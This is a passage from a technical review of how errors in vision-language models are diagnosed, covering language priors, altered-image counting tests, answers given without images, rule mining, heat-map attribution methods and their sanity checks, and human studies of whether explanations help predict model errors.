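The wrong answers are more useful for diagnosis. Pythia got the perception question right in about 58% of the cases where it got the reasoning question wrong. If it identifies the bananas as yellow but still answers that they aren't ripe, a sharper photograph probably won't help. But Selvaraju and colleagues note that a model can fail a perception question because it misunderstands the wording. It can also pass one without using the photograph, since most bananas are yellow.

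### A third leg and a fourth stripe

The training sets of current VLMs are too large to re-sort easily in the way VQA-CP requires, so researchers change the pictures instead. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones overall and 2.12% on animals with an extra leg.

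The models wrongly gave the answer that fit the ordinary version 75.7% of the time. Removing the background raised their accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of these answers to 35.12%, so the background was part of the cause. Not all of the tasks were easy for people, who scored between roughly 45% and 96% under a time limit.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives evidence that models don't fail here simply because they are bad at counting legs. Two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals from the study by Vo and colleagues, but close to 100% on a companion set of animal-counting questions without the conflict.

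The best evidence for newer models comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a similar test using 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of one feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 96.9% to 47.5%. The best open models did better on the altered pictures, where Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6% and Qwen3.8 27B scored 62.1%. The majority answer among 25 people was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

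These scores don't show how much models have improved since 2025, because the questions were multiple choice with four options and most of the counts were small. The researchers also switched reasoning off, though switching it on for four of the models raised their accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The models gave the usual count in 77% of their wrong answers. They gave it more often when a part was missing (64 to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22 to 36%). Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognized the parrot from the picture. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and by the same amount when they added a warning that some pictures might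 be altered.

When a model answers "two" for a three-legged chicken, the error differs a little from the language-prior errors in the older studies. The model used the picture to recognize the chicken, but the third leg had no effect on its answer. The same model might do well on a test that swaps the chicken for a dog.

Models also vary a lot. When common knowledge and a misleading instruction both contradicted the picture in *V-FAT* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option 95.36% of the time and Seed 1.6 only 50.66%. An engineer therefore can't infer much about a particular model from a finding that VLMs follow their priors.

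### Answers about missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no picture attached. The models should have pointed out that the picture was missing, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the others tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a license plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most of the models. The models pointed out the missing picture more often in their consumer apps than through the developer interfaces.

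Some of these answers are correct. The researchers ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The average mirage score was 70 to 80%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without the pictures (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the two accuracies, is therefore 63%. But that includes lucky guesses, since random guessing would get 25% right with four options per question. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still high for questions that are supposed to require a picture.

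Questions can contain unintended clues to their answers. A small text-only model trained on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, beat both the leading vision-language models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

The results also depend on how the experimenter removes the picture. When GPT-5.1 was told that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. A test that mentions the missing picture can therefore underestimate how well a model does without one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also used blank pictures and real pictures of the right kind that didn't belong to the question. After the model was trained to decline such questions, it stopped answering when the picture was blank, but it still answered some questions when the picture was the wrong one.

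*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model could give the same answer with and without the picture for two reasons, which the answers alone can't distinguish. The model might answer from the wording of the question without using visual information, or it might form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer from that. Cleaning up the training text might fix the first problem but probably not the second. The paper bases this account on measurements inside two open models and presents it as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

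### Whether altered inputs are a fair test

Images of three-legged chickens are rare, and so are questions about a photograph that isn't supplied. A model could fail on such inputs because they are unlike anything in its training data. If so, the failures would be weak evidence about why it makes errors on ordinary photographs.

An artificial look is not enough to cause the failures, because models scored 91.6% on the ordinary pictures in *CounterCount*, which came from the same image generator as the altered ones. If the altered pictures merely confused the models, the wrong counts should have been more scattered. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested models on unnatural pictures in which two cues conflict, such as the foreground and the background. The models typically recognized at least one of the cues well over 90% of the time, which rules out general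 confusion, though a model could still have missed the other cue.

The high human scores are a weaker reply because they show only that the pictures are clear, and a clear picture can still be unfamiliar to a model. The editing step might also leave traces that affect the answers. Repainting a leg without changing the number of legs would test for that.

Real photographs avoid the problem, and the balanced pairs in VQA-v2 show that language priors matter there too. But two real photographs usually differ in many ways, so a changed answer is harder to attribute to any one difference, and for an unusual banana there may be no second photograph. Alzahrani and colleagues used generated pictures for this reason. Still, a failure rate on altered pictures can't show what share of everyday errors comes from priors, because in ordinary photographs the usual answer is usually right.

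### Rules mined from a model's answers

All these experiments start with a suspicion, such as that the model ignores extra legs. Two studies instead searched for suspicious patterns automatically. *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (Manjunatha, Saini and Davis, 2019) recorded the words of more than 200,000 questions, the model's answer to each, and the kind of image patch that received the most attention, which requires access to the network. A data-mining algorithm then listed combinations that often occurred together. For example, the words "how", "many" and "leg" and a patch showing a giraffe often occurred with the answer "4".

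A rule's support is the share of all questions that fit the whole rule. Its confidence is the share of questions with the rule's words and patch that got the rule's answer. The giraffe rule has a confidence of 33%, and its support amounts to about five questions. A rule that zebras have 100 stripes has a confidence of 76% and covers about 26 questions.

A rule like this doesn't show that anything is wrong, because giraffes do have four legs and a model that counted them carefully would produce the same rule. The zebra rule is more suspicious, because few zebras in photographs have exactly 100 visible stripes. Some rules include no image patch, such as one that links "why" and "blurry" to "movement". Manjunatha and colleagues take these as a strong sign that the model memorized the answer, but blurry photographs may instead vary too much for any one kind of patch to stand out. Asking the same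 question about a sharp photograph would be a better test.

Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, looked for rules that predict the mistakes of a model called ViLBERT. They described each question by its words, the objects in the picture and an automatic caption, then searched for combinations on which the model was usually wrong. It failed 82.7% of the "what" questions containing the word "letter", and 90.7% of the "what time" questions with a clock in the picture. The 404 rules they kept covered only 14.1% of its errors, so most errors fit no simple pattern.

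Some of the rules exposed problems with the scoring. ViLBERT failed every question that began "where are the" and mentioned clothing, but in one case it had answered "field" when the answer key had "soccer field".

The rules about letters, signs and web addresses suggest that ViLBERT could not read text in pictures. Gao and colleagues therefore sent the questions that matched such rules to another model, which also receives any text that a separate program extracts from the picture. The overall score rose from 69.64% to 69.82%. They redirected only 3.86% of the questions, so the score on those rose by nearly five points, and ViLBERT's inability to read text was probably the cause of some of its errors on them.

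### The traffic light again

Changing the question or the image is a fairly direct way to test two of the possible reasons a model calls the red traffic light green. Suppose the photograph also shows a green pedestrian signal.

| Change to the input | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | The model still answers "green" | The question alone is enough to produce the answer, as with a language prior |
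| Edit the pedestrian signal to red | The answer changes to "red" | The model was answering about the pedestrian signal |
| Specify the signal for cars in the question | The answer changes to "red" | The model had misread the question |
| Edit the signal for cars to yellow, then switch it off | The model answers "green" each time | The color of that signal has little or no effect on the answer |

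No single row is conclusive. A model could answer "green" because of a prior when it doesn't have the photograph, but because of the pedestrian signal when it does. If editing that signal changes the answer, the prior can't be the whole explanation.

The engineer should also repeat each version many times. In the earlier example of a weak visual signal and a stronger prior, the probability of "green" was about 62% with the picture and would be about 82% without it. With one try each, the model would probably answer "green" both times, and the picture would seem to have no effect. If the model samples its answers, a hundred tries of each version would show the difference.

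If the model answers "green" whatever the color of the signal for cars, the engineer knows that the color does not affect the answer, but not which component is responsible. The vision encoder might have blurred the lamp into the background, the adapter might have dropped its color, or the decoder might have received the color and not used it. All three faults would produce the same answers.

Rewording the question can sometimes narrow down where the error arose. If a model built like LLaVA-1.5 reliably reports red, yellow and off when the question specifies the signal, its visual tokens must contain that information, because they don't depend on the question. In that case, the original error arose in the decoder. But if every wording fails, the color could have been lost at any of the three stages, and further changes to the input can't show which.

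## Heat maps of the input, and tests against known causes

A heat map scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the answer, and shows the scores as colors over the photograph or the words of the question. If LLaVA-1.5 called the black hydrant red and the map was brightest on the car behind the hydrant, the map would point to a likely cause before anyone had thought of editing out the car. How good that evidence is would depend on what the scores measure, which differs among four common methods.

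### Four ways to score the input

The simplest map for a VLM comes from its attention weights. The heads already compute a weight for every visual token, so a researcher only has to average the weights at one layer and lay them over the picture. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, average over all H heads and all T tokens of the answer:

m(s) = (1 / HT) × Σₕ Σₜ A(h, t, s)

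A(h, t, s) is the weight that head h gives to image patch s at answer token t. In LLaVA-1.5 this produces 576 scores, one for each patch. A score reflects how much of a patch's value the heads passed on, but not what that value contained or whether it favored "red". The visual token for one patch also contains information about its surroundings, so a high-scoring patch may not be where the information came from.

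Occlusion covers one region at a time and measures how much the model's confidence drops:

score of region r = P(answer, whole image) − P(answer, image with r covered)

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, applied occlusion to an early VQA model by placing a gray patch over each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn, which takes 256 runs plus one for the whole image. They scored each word of the question by leaving it out. Occlusion also works on a closed model if the company reports answer probabilities.

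The other two methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the network's numbers changes slightly. Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks, the image networks in most early VQA models. The last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the answer's score y over the Z positions of feature map k to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

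w(k) = (1 / Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂A(k, i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ w(k) A(k, i, j))

Suppose y is the score for "red", and two feature maps, one responding to red surfaces and the other to leaves, have weights of 2 and −1. A position with activations of 0.5 and 0.2 gets 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A position with activations of 0.1 and 0.6 gets −0.4, which is set to 0, so evidence against the answer disappears from the map.

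Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image or an empty question. The method moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the probability of the answer, xᵢ is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the whole change in probability among the parts of the input. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. If the baseline is a black image, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0 for every black pixel, so a completely black hydrant gets a score of 0 however the network uses it.

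### Two cues that each suffice

These methods can disagree even when all of them work as intended. Suppose a red car behind the hydrant and a red stop sign beside it can each make the model answer "red". Let a be 1 if the car is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for the sign. The score for "red" is

F = a + b − ab

which is 1 if either cue is present and 0 if neither is. Both are present, so a = b = 1.

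Covering the car leaves the score at 1 because the sign is enough, so occlusion gives the car 1 − 1 = 0. It gives the sign 0 for the same reason. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each cue 0.5. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, and both cues equal α along the path, so the car's score is the integral of 1 − α from 0 to 1. The calculation for the sign is the same. If a and b are two positions in one feature map, Grad-CAM uses only the gradients at the input, where 1 − b and 1 − a are both 0, so the map is blank. The formula does not determine attention weights, so a head could divide its weight between the cues or give it all to one.

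*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes another kind of score, computed by giving the model each part of the image on its own. Each cue alone raises F from 0 to 1.

| Method | What the score measures | Car | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The drop when this cue alone disappears | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | The effect of slight changes at the input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | The cue's share of the rise from the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
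| Showing one part alone | The rise when only this cue is present | 1 | 1 |

Removing either cue alone would not change the answer, so neither counts as a cause of the error, and occlusion correctly gives both 0. Removing both would change the answer, but a blank map would give an engineer no reason to try that. An engineer with the integrated gradients map would see two bright spots, remove the car, find that the model still answers "red", and perhaps wrongly conclude that the car did not contribute to the answer.

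### Where people and models look

Early work on VQA compared heat maps with the parts of a photograph that people use. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed workers a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. Other people then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photographs and 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything they needed.

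The researchers ranked the cells of each map on a 14 by 14 grid and measured how well model and human rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Goyal and colleagues used the same human maps to test occlusion and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. Their VQA model had no attention mechanism.

| Map compared with the human map | Correlation |
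|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| A general prediction of where people look, ignoring the question | 0.497 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.292 |
| Attention in HieCoAtt, the more accurate of two VQA models | 0.264 |
| Attention in SAN | 0.249 |
| Occlusion | 0.173 |

The general prediction did well mainly because people tend to look at the center of a photograph. When Das and colleagues dropped the human maps that favored the center, its correlation with the remaining maps fell to −0.063. HieCoAtt's fell to 0.114 and SAN's to 0.038, so the VQA models' attention was only weakly related to the question.

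A low correlation may mean that the model used the wrong part of the photograph, or that it used the right part and the map failed to show it. These two problems call for different responses. A model also doesn't have to use the same regions as a person to be right, since it can answer "What covers the ground?" about as well from snow on the roofs as from snow on the ground. HieCoAtt was somewhat more accurate than SAN (62.1% against 58.9%) and matched people slightly better, but two models are too few to establish a link.

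Goyal and colleagues came closer to diagnosing errors by counting how often covering part of the input changed the model's answer. From this count, they could predict with 72% accuracy whether the original answer was right. The model was right 60% of the time, so the count was modestly better than always predicting a right answer.

### Important words that the model ignored

The best evidence that heat maps can diagnose errors comes from maps of the question's words. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to a VQA model that scored 61.1% on VQA-v1, using an empty question with the same photograph as the baseline. For one photograph, the model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. The map gave high scores to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks".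 The researchers therefore replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and the model still answered "very", as it did when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

Across many questions, generic words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had the highest scores, while nouns often had very low ones. The researchers first tested this by deleting every word except those that most often scored highest. With "color" as the only remaining word, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy, and with empty questions it still kept 44.3% of it. They then replaced the subject of each question with a noun that usually got a low score, such as "tweet" or "childhood". Among the questions the model had originally answered correctly, 75.6% still got the same answer.

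The third test used prefixes that add nothing to a question but contain words with high scores. The controls were prefixes made of words with low scores.

| Prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Correct with all three of these | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
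| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Correct with all three controls | 46.9% |

The maps predicted which harmless-looking phrases would make the model fail, and the controls show that an unexpected prefix alone does much less damage. A test on a text-only reading model supports this. Other researchers had tried to mislead such models by adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that these attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

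The evidence is limited because it compares only three prefixes with three others, and the two sets differ in more than their scores. For example, "what is the answer to" begins like a separate question, which might itself confuse the model. Agrawal and colleagues had also shown two years earlier, without heat maps, that VQA models often ignore the second half of a question. Mudrakarta and colleagues reply that their maps explain this result, because several of the high-scoring words usually come first, and that the maps led them to new attacks, such as replacing the subject.

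Words are also easier to work with than images. A question has perhaps ten words, each with a meaning, and anyone can delete or replace one. Covering some of the thousands of pixels in a photograph can create an unnatural picture. Finally, the study exposed a general weakness of the model but did not trace particular wrong answers on ordinary questions to their causes.

### Networks with random weights

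A map that explains a network should at least change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing image classifiers' learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

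Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. This is probably because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which keeps the picture visible whatever the network does.

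Guided backpropagation's maps also agreed best with people in the VQA comparison. Some of that agreement may have come from the outlines of objects that people tend to look at, rather than from anything the VQA model did. Looking sensible is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful to the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. In a picture with a single object, maps for a trained network and a random network may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. That result weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it also means that a method can pass on one set of images and fail on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that passing is a minimum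 requirement, since a method can pass both tests and still be useless for a particular purpose.

### Planted bugs and hidden cues

A heat map of an error is easier to judge when the experimenter has caused the error. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 explanation methods they tested correctly put much of their weight on the background.

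The methods did worse at revealing another bug, mislabeled training pictures. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, then compared the network's maps of those pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps were similar, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. A map shows where the network found its evidence, and the dog is in the same place whether the label is "dog" or "bird", so the map won't reveal that the label was wrong.

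In the first of these experiments, the researchers knew about the background, so they could check whether the maps highlighted it. An engineer investigating a real error usually doesn't know what to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore trained networks to rely on a cue unrelated to the task, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to other pictures and checking that the network changed its answer to the class that went with the cue.

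The maps usually highlighted the tag when a picture contained it, but no map can highlight the tag if the engineer has only pictures without it. The maps did not reliably indicate a blurred background, probably because blur is a property of a region rather than an object in it. Maps from a network that relied on the tag differed somewhat from those of a normal network, but an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison.

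The methods also gave false alarms. The table compares each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method's map should match the ideal closely for the network that relies on the tag, but not for the network that ignores it. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture.

| Method | X-rays, relies on tag | X-rays, ignores tag | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, ignores tag |
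|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods partly distinguished the two networks on X-rays but hardly did so on dogs, where the plain gradient even matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. The measure of similarity is crude, but an engineer who saw the tag highlighted on a picture of a dog would have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to argue that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all. But a person would still find it hard to recognize a cue that a map can't display, such as blur.

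### A theorem about what scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one large family of methods has fundamental limits, so these failures may not simply come from poor methods that someone could improve. The methods in this family share two properties that people generally consider desirable.

A method is complete if its scores φ always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over the baseline:

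Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

When a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range. It makes two assumptions:

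- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models with any given behavior inside that range and simple, piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally qualify.

Suppose the user has to decide between two behaviors, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", using only the scores. Sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the second behavior in the worst case among all models that have it. Specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out in the worst case among all models with the first behavior. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

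specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so the scores can't guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with one feature shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the method to give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, so increasing the feature slightly raises f and lowers g. Linearity lets the proof use the same construction for models with many features.

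The theorem does not cover occlusion, Grad-CAM or attention weights, because they are not complete. In the example with two cues, the occlusion scores add up to 0 although F rises by 1. The theorem also describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and tried to predict from the scores how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. All the methods did about as well as guessing, including plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover. But the effects of single pixels are hard to predict, and VQA engineers care more about whole objects.

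An alternative is to change the feature many times and record the output. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the output depends on the features, with no false alarms. An engineer who already suspects a particular traffic light needs far fewer runs, because a handful of edits to it will show whether the output depends on it.

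*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit, which applies to features that tend to occur together, as neighboring pixels do. If equally good models rank such features differently, no ranking can be complete, faithful to each model and the same for all of them at once. This matters less for explaining one network's wrong answer, but it means a map may look quite different after retraining even if the model's behavior has barely changed.

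### Tests on current vision-language models

The tests with planted causes used small image classifiers. Experiments on recent VLMs mostly delete the region that a map highlights and check whether the answer changes. *AnswerMap* has the most detailed comparison and also introduces a new method. The method cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band to the model separately, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid.

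The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. In the deletion test, the researchers grayed out the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells for questions the model had answered correctly. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate. In the pointing test, the model indicated where an object was, and the score is the chance that the map ranked that spot above a random one.

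| Map | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% | 0.65 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% | 0.66 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% | 0.38 |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% | 0.49 |

Attention alone did poorly. On GQA, graying out the most attended cells changed fewer answers than graying out random ones. *AnswerMap* cites other work that found much of the attention goes to "sink" tokens unrelated to the question. Because a head's weights must add up to one, it has to assign weight to some tokens even when none are useful.

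The new method did best in both tests, but it uses a different question from the original one. The map shows whether a band contains a street sign, but not what is written on the sign. The deletion test also used correct answers, and a region can be necessary for a right answer without explaining why the model gets a similar question wrong.

Other results for attention vary. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) presents a model with a component that selects image regions. Covering the regions with the most attention cut the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while covering random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Attention maps can therefore be informative, at least in a model with a component built to select regions. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), every medical VLM failed at least one of three tests of its heat maps, which checked overlap with regions marked by doctors and the effect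 of covering small patches. Image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests.

Mann and colleagues tested whether correct answers go with a single, sharp bright spot in the attention map and wrong answers with a scattered map. They found almost no correlation in LLaVA-1.5 and two other open models. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of separate bright spots and −0.012 for an overall measure of how spread out the attention was. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, though masking that much of a picture would do some damage wherever the patches were. The two findings are compatible because a model needs visual information to answer, but can get it from the right place and still be wrong.

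### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of heat maps can accept most of these results, because they see a map as a source of hypotheses to be tested by separate experiments. Mudrakarta and colleagues worked this way, and so did others. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, a map showed that a text model treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which few people would have thought to test for. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) used word scores to write questions that made VQA models intended for blind people fail.

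This is a good reply when suggestions are easy to test, as they are for words, but a map also influences which experiments people skip. Occlusion would show nothing for the car and the stop sign, and an engineer who trusted it would investigate no further. A blurred background or a wrong label in the training data would not appear as a bright spot either. False alarms do less harm because the follow-up experiment exposes them, but a map with many of them would be no better than a list of everything in the photograph.

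A map should therefore be judged by how much faster it leads to the cause than an engineer's own guesses would. The control prefixes allow a rough comparison of this kind for words, and the maps did well. The deletion tests on VLMs don't allow one for images. They start from correct answers, and they compare the maps with random regions, whereas an engineer who looks at the photograph can do better than random.

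Adebayo and colleagues recommend a narrower use, in which someone who already suspects a visible cue makes maps for pictures that contain it and for the answer it supposedly favors. Because these maps can give false alarms, a bright spot on the cue would still need to be confirmed by testing the model on an edited picture.

When a model calls the red traffic light green, a heat map would be most useful if it highlighted the pedestrian signal, because editing that signal would test whether it caused the error. A map that highlights the traffic light itself is harder to interpret, and Mann and colleagues cite evidence that VLMs often attend to the right region but reason incorrectly about it.

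An occlusion map that keeps the sign of each score can narrow down the cause of an error a little. In the earlier example of a weak visual signal and a stronger prior, the light was evidence for "red", so covering it would raise the probability of "green" from about 62% to 82%, giving the light a score of about −0.20 for "green". From the negative score, an engineer would know that the model had detected some of the redness. A map that shows only the size of each score would lose this clue, and Grad-CAM discards negative totals.

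More than one cause can produce a positive score. The encoder may have lost the color and passed on only the presence of a traffic light, so the decoder gave the usual answer for traffic lights. Or the encoder may have passed on the color too, but the decoder ignored it. In both cases, covering the light removes the reason for answering "green", so the map has the same bright spot whether or not the encoder passed on that the light was red.

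## Studies of whether explanations help people foresee errors

An explanation can only help someone who interprets it correctly, so several research groups have tested VQA explanations on people. In the usual design, participants see a photograph and a question, and some also see an explanation, such as a heat map or the model's written reasons. All participants then predict whether the model will answer correctly, or what it will answer. If an explanation conveys how the model works, people who see it should predict better than people who don't.

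The overall share of correct predictions can be high even when people foresee none of a model's errors. For example, a person who always predicts success is right 90% of the time about a model with 90% accuracy. It is therefore useful to know how often people trusted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones.

### Practice with and without explanations

In *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict the behavior of HieCoAtt, one of the models whose attention Das and colleagues had compared with people's. Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs. For the first 50, some workers learned after each prediction what the model had done. The last 50 were the test, and nobody got feedback.

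Without feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 62.66% of the time, slightly better than the 58.29% they would have reached by always predicting success. Feedback raised their accuracy by 13.09 points. Other workers had to predict the model's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%. The workers had learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" when asked about rain, and that it counted people from the rough layout of the scene.

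The researchers also tried three explanations: bars showing the model's confidence in its five leading answers (without naming them), attention maps over the photograph and the question, and Grad-CAM maps. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The 280 workers were split across two tasks and at least seven conditions, so each group had roughly 20 people or fewer. The study could therefore have missed a gain of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the gain from feedback.

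The Grad-CAM maps contained some information about failure. A small network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% when given the question and ordinary image features. However, the network was trained on thousands of examples, while the workers had 50. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

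### A guessing game

Explanations might be more useful in a conversation, where people can follow up on a suspicious answer. For *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) designed a game in which a VQA model answers questions about a secret picture, and the player has to pick it out of five similar ones. Some of the answers are wrong, so the player must decide which to believe. In the main experiment, 69 online workers played 1,469 games, and most of them alternated between sessions with and without explanations.

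Players won 69.29% of games with explanations and 61.85% without them. The gain came mainly from one type of explanation, in which the model also answered five questions similar to the player's. The group that saw these answers won 71.48% of games with them and 64.54% without them. Attention maps alone raised the rate from 64.92% to 66.67%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Answers to related questions are more like the feedback in the earlier study than like a heat map. In one game, the model's related answers also reported a toilet in a picture without an obvious one, so the player asked about a sink before choosing. The player learned more about the model's behavior, but nothing about how it had reached its answer.

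Players won less often with explanations that independent raters judged wrong than with no explanations, perhaps because they stopped believing correct answers. Correct explanations did not raise the win rate overall, but when most of the model's answers in a game were wrong, players did significantly better if they had at least one correct explanation. Players also won more often with explanations they had rated as very helpful before learning the outcome. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall difference because they sort the games afterward, and a clear photograph could produce both a good explanation and a win.

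### Relevant regions for wrong answers

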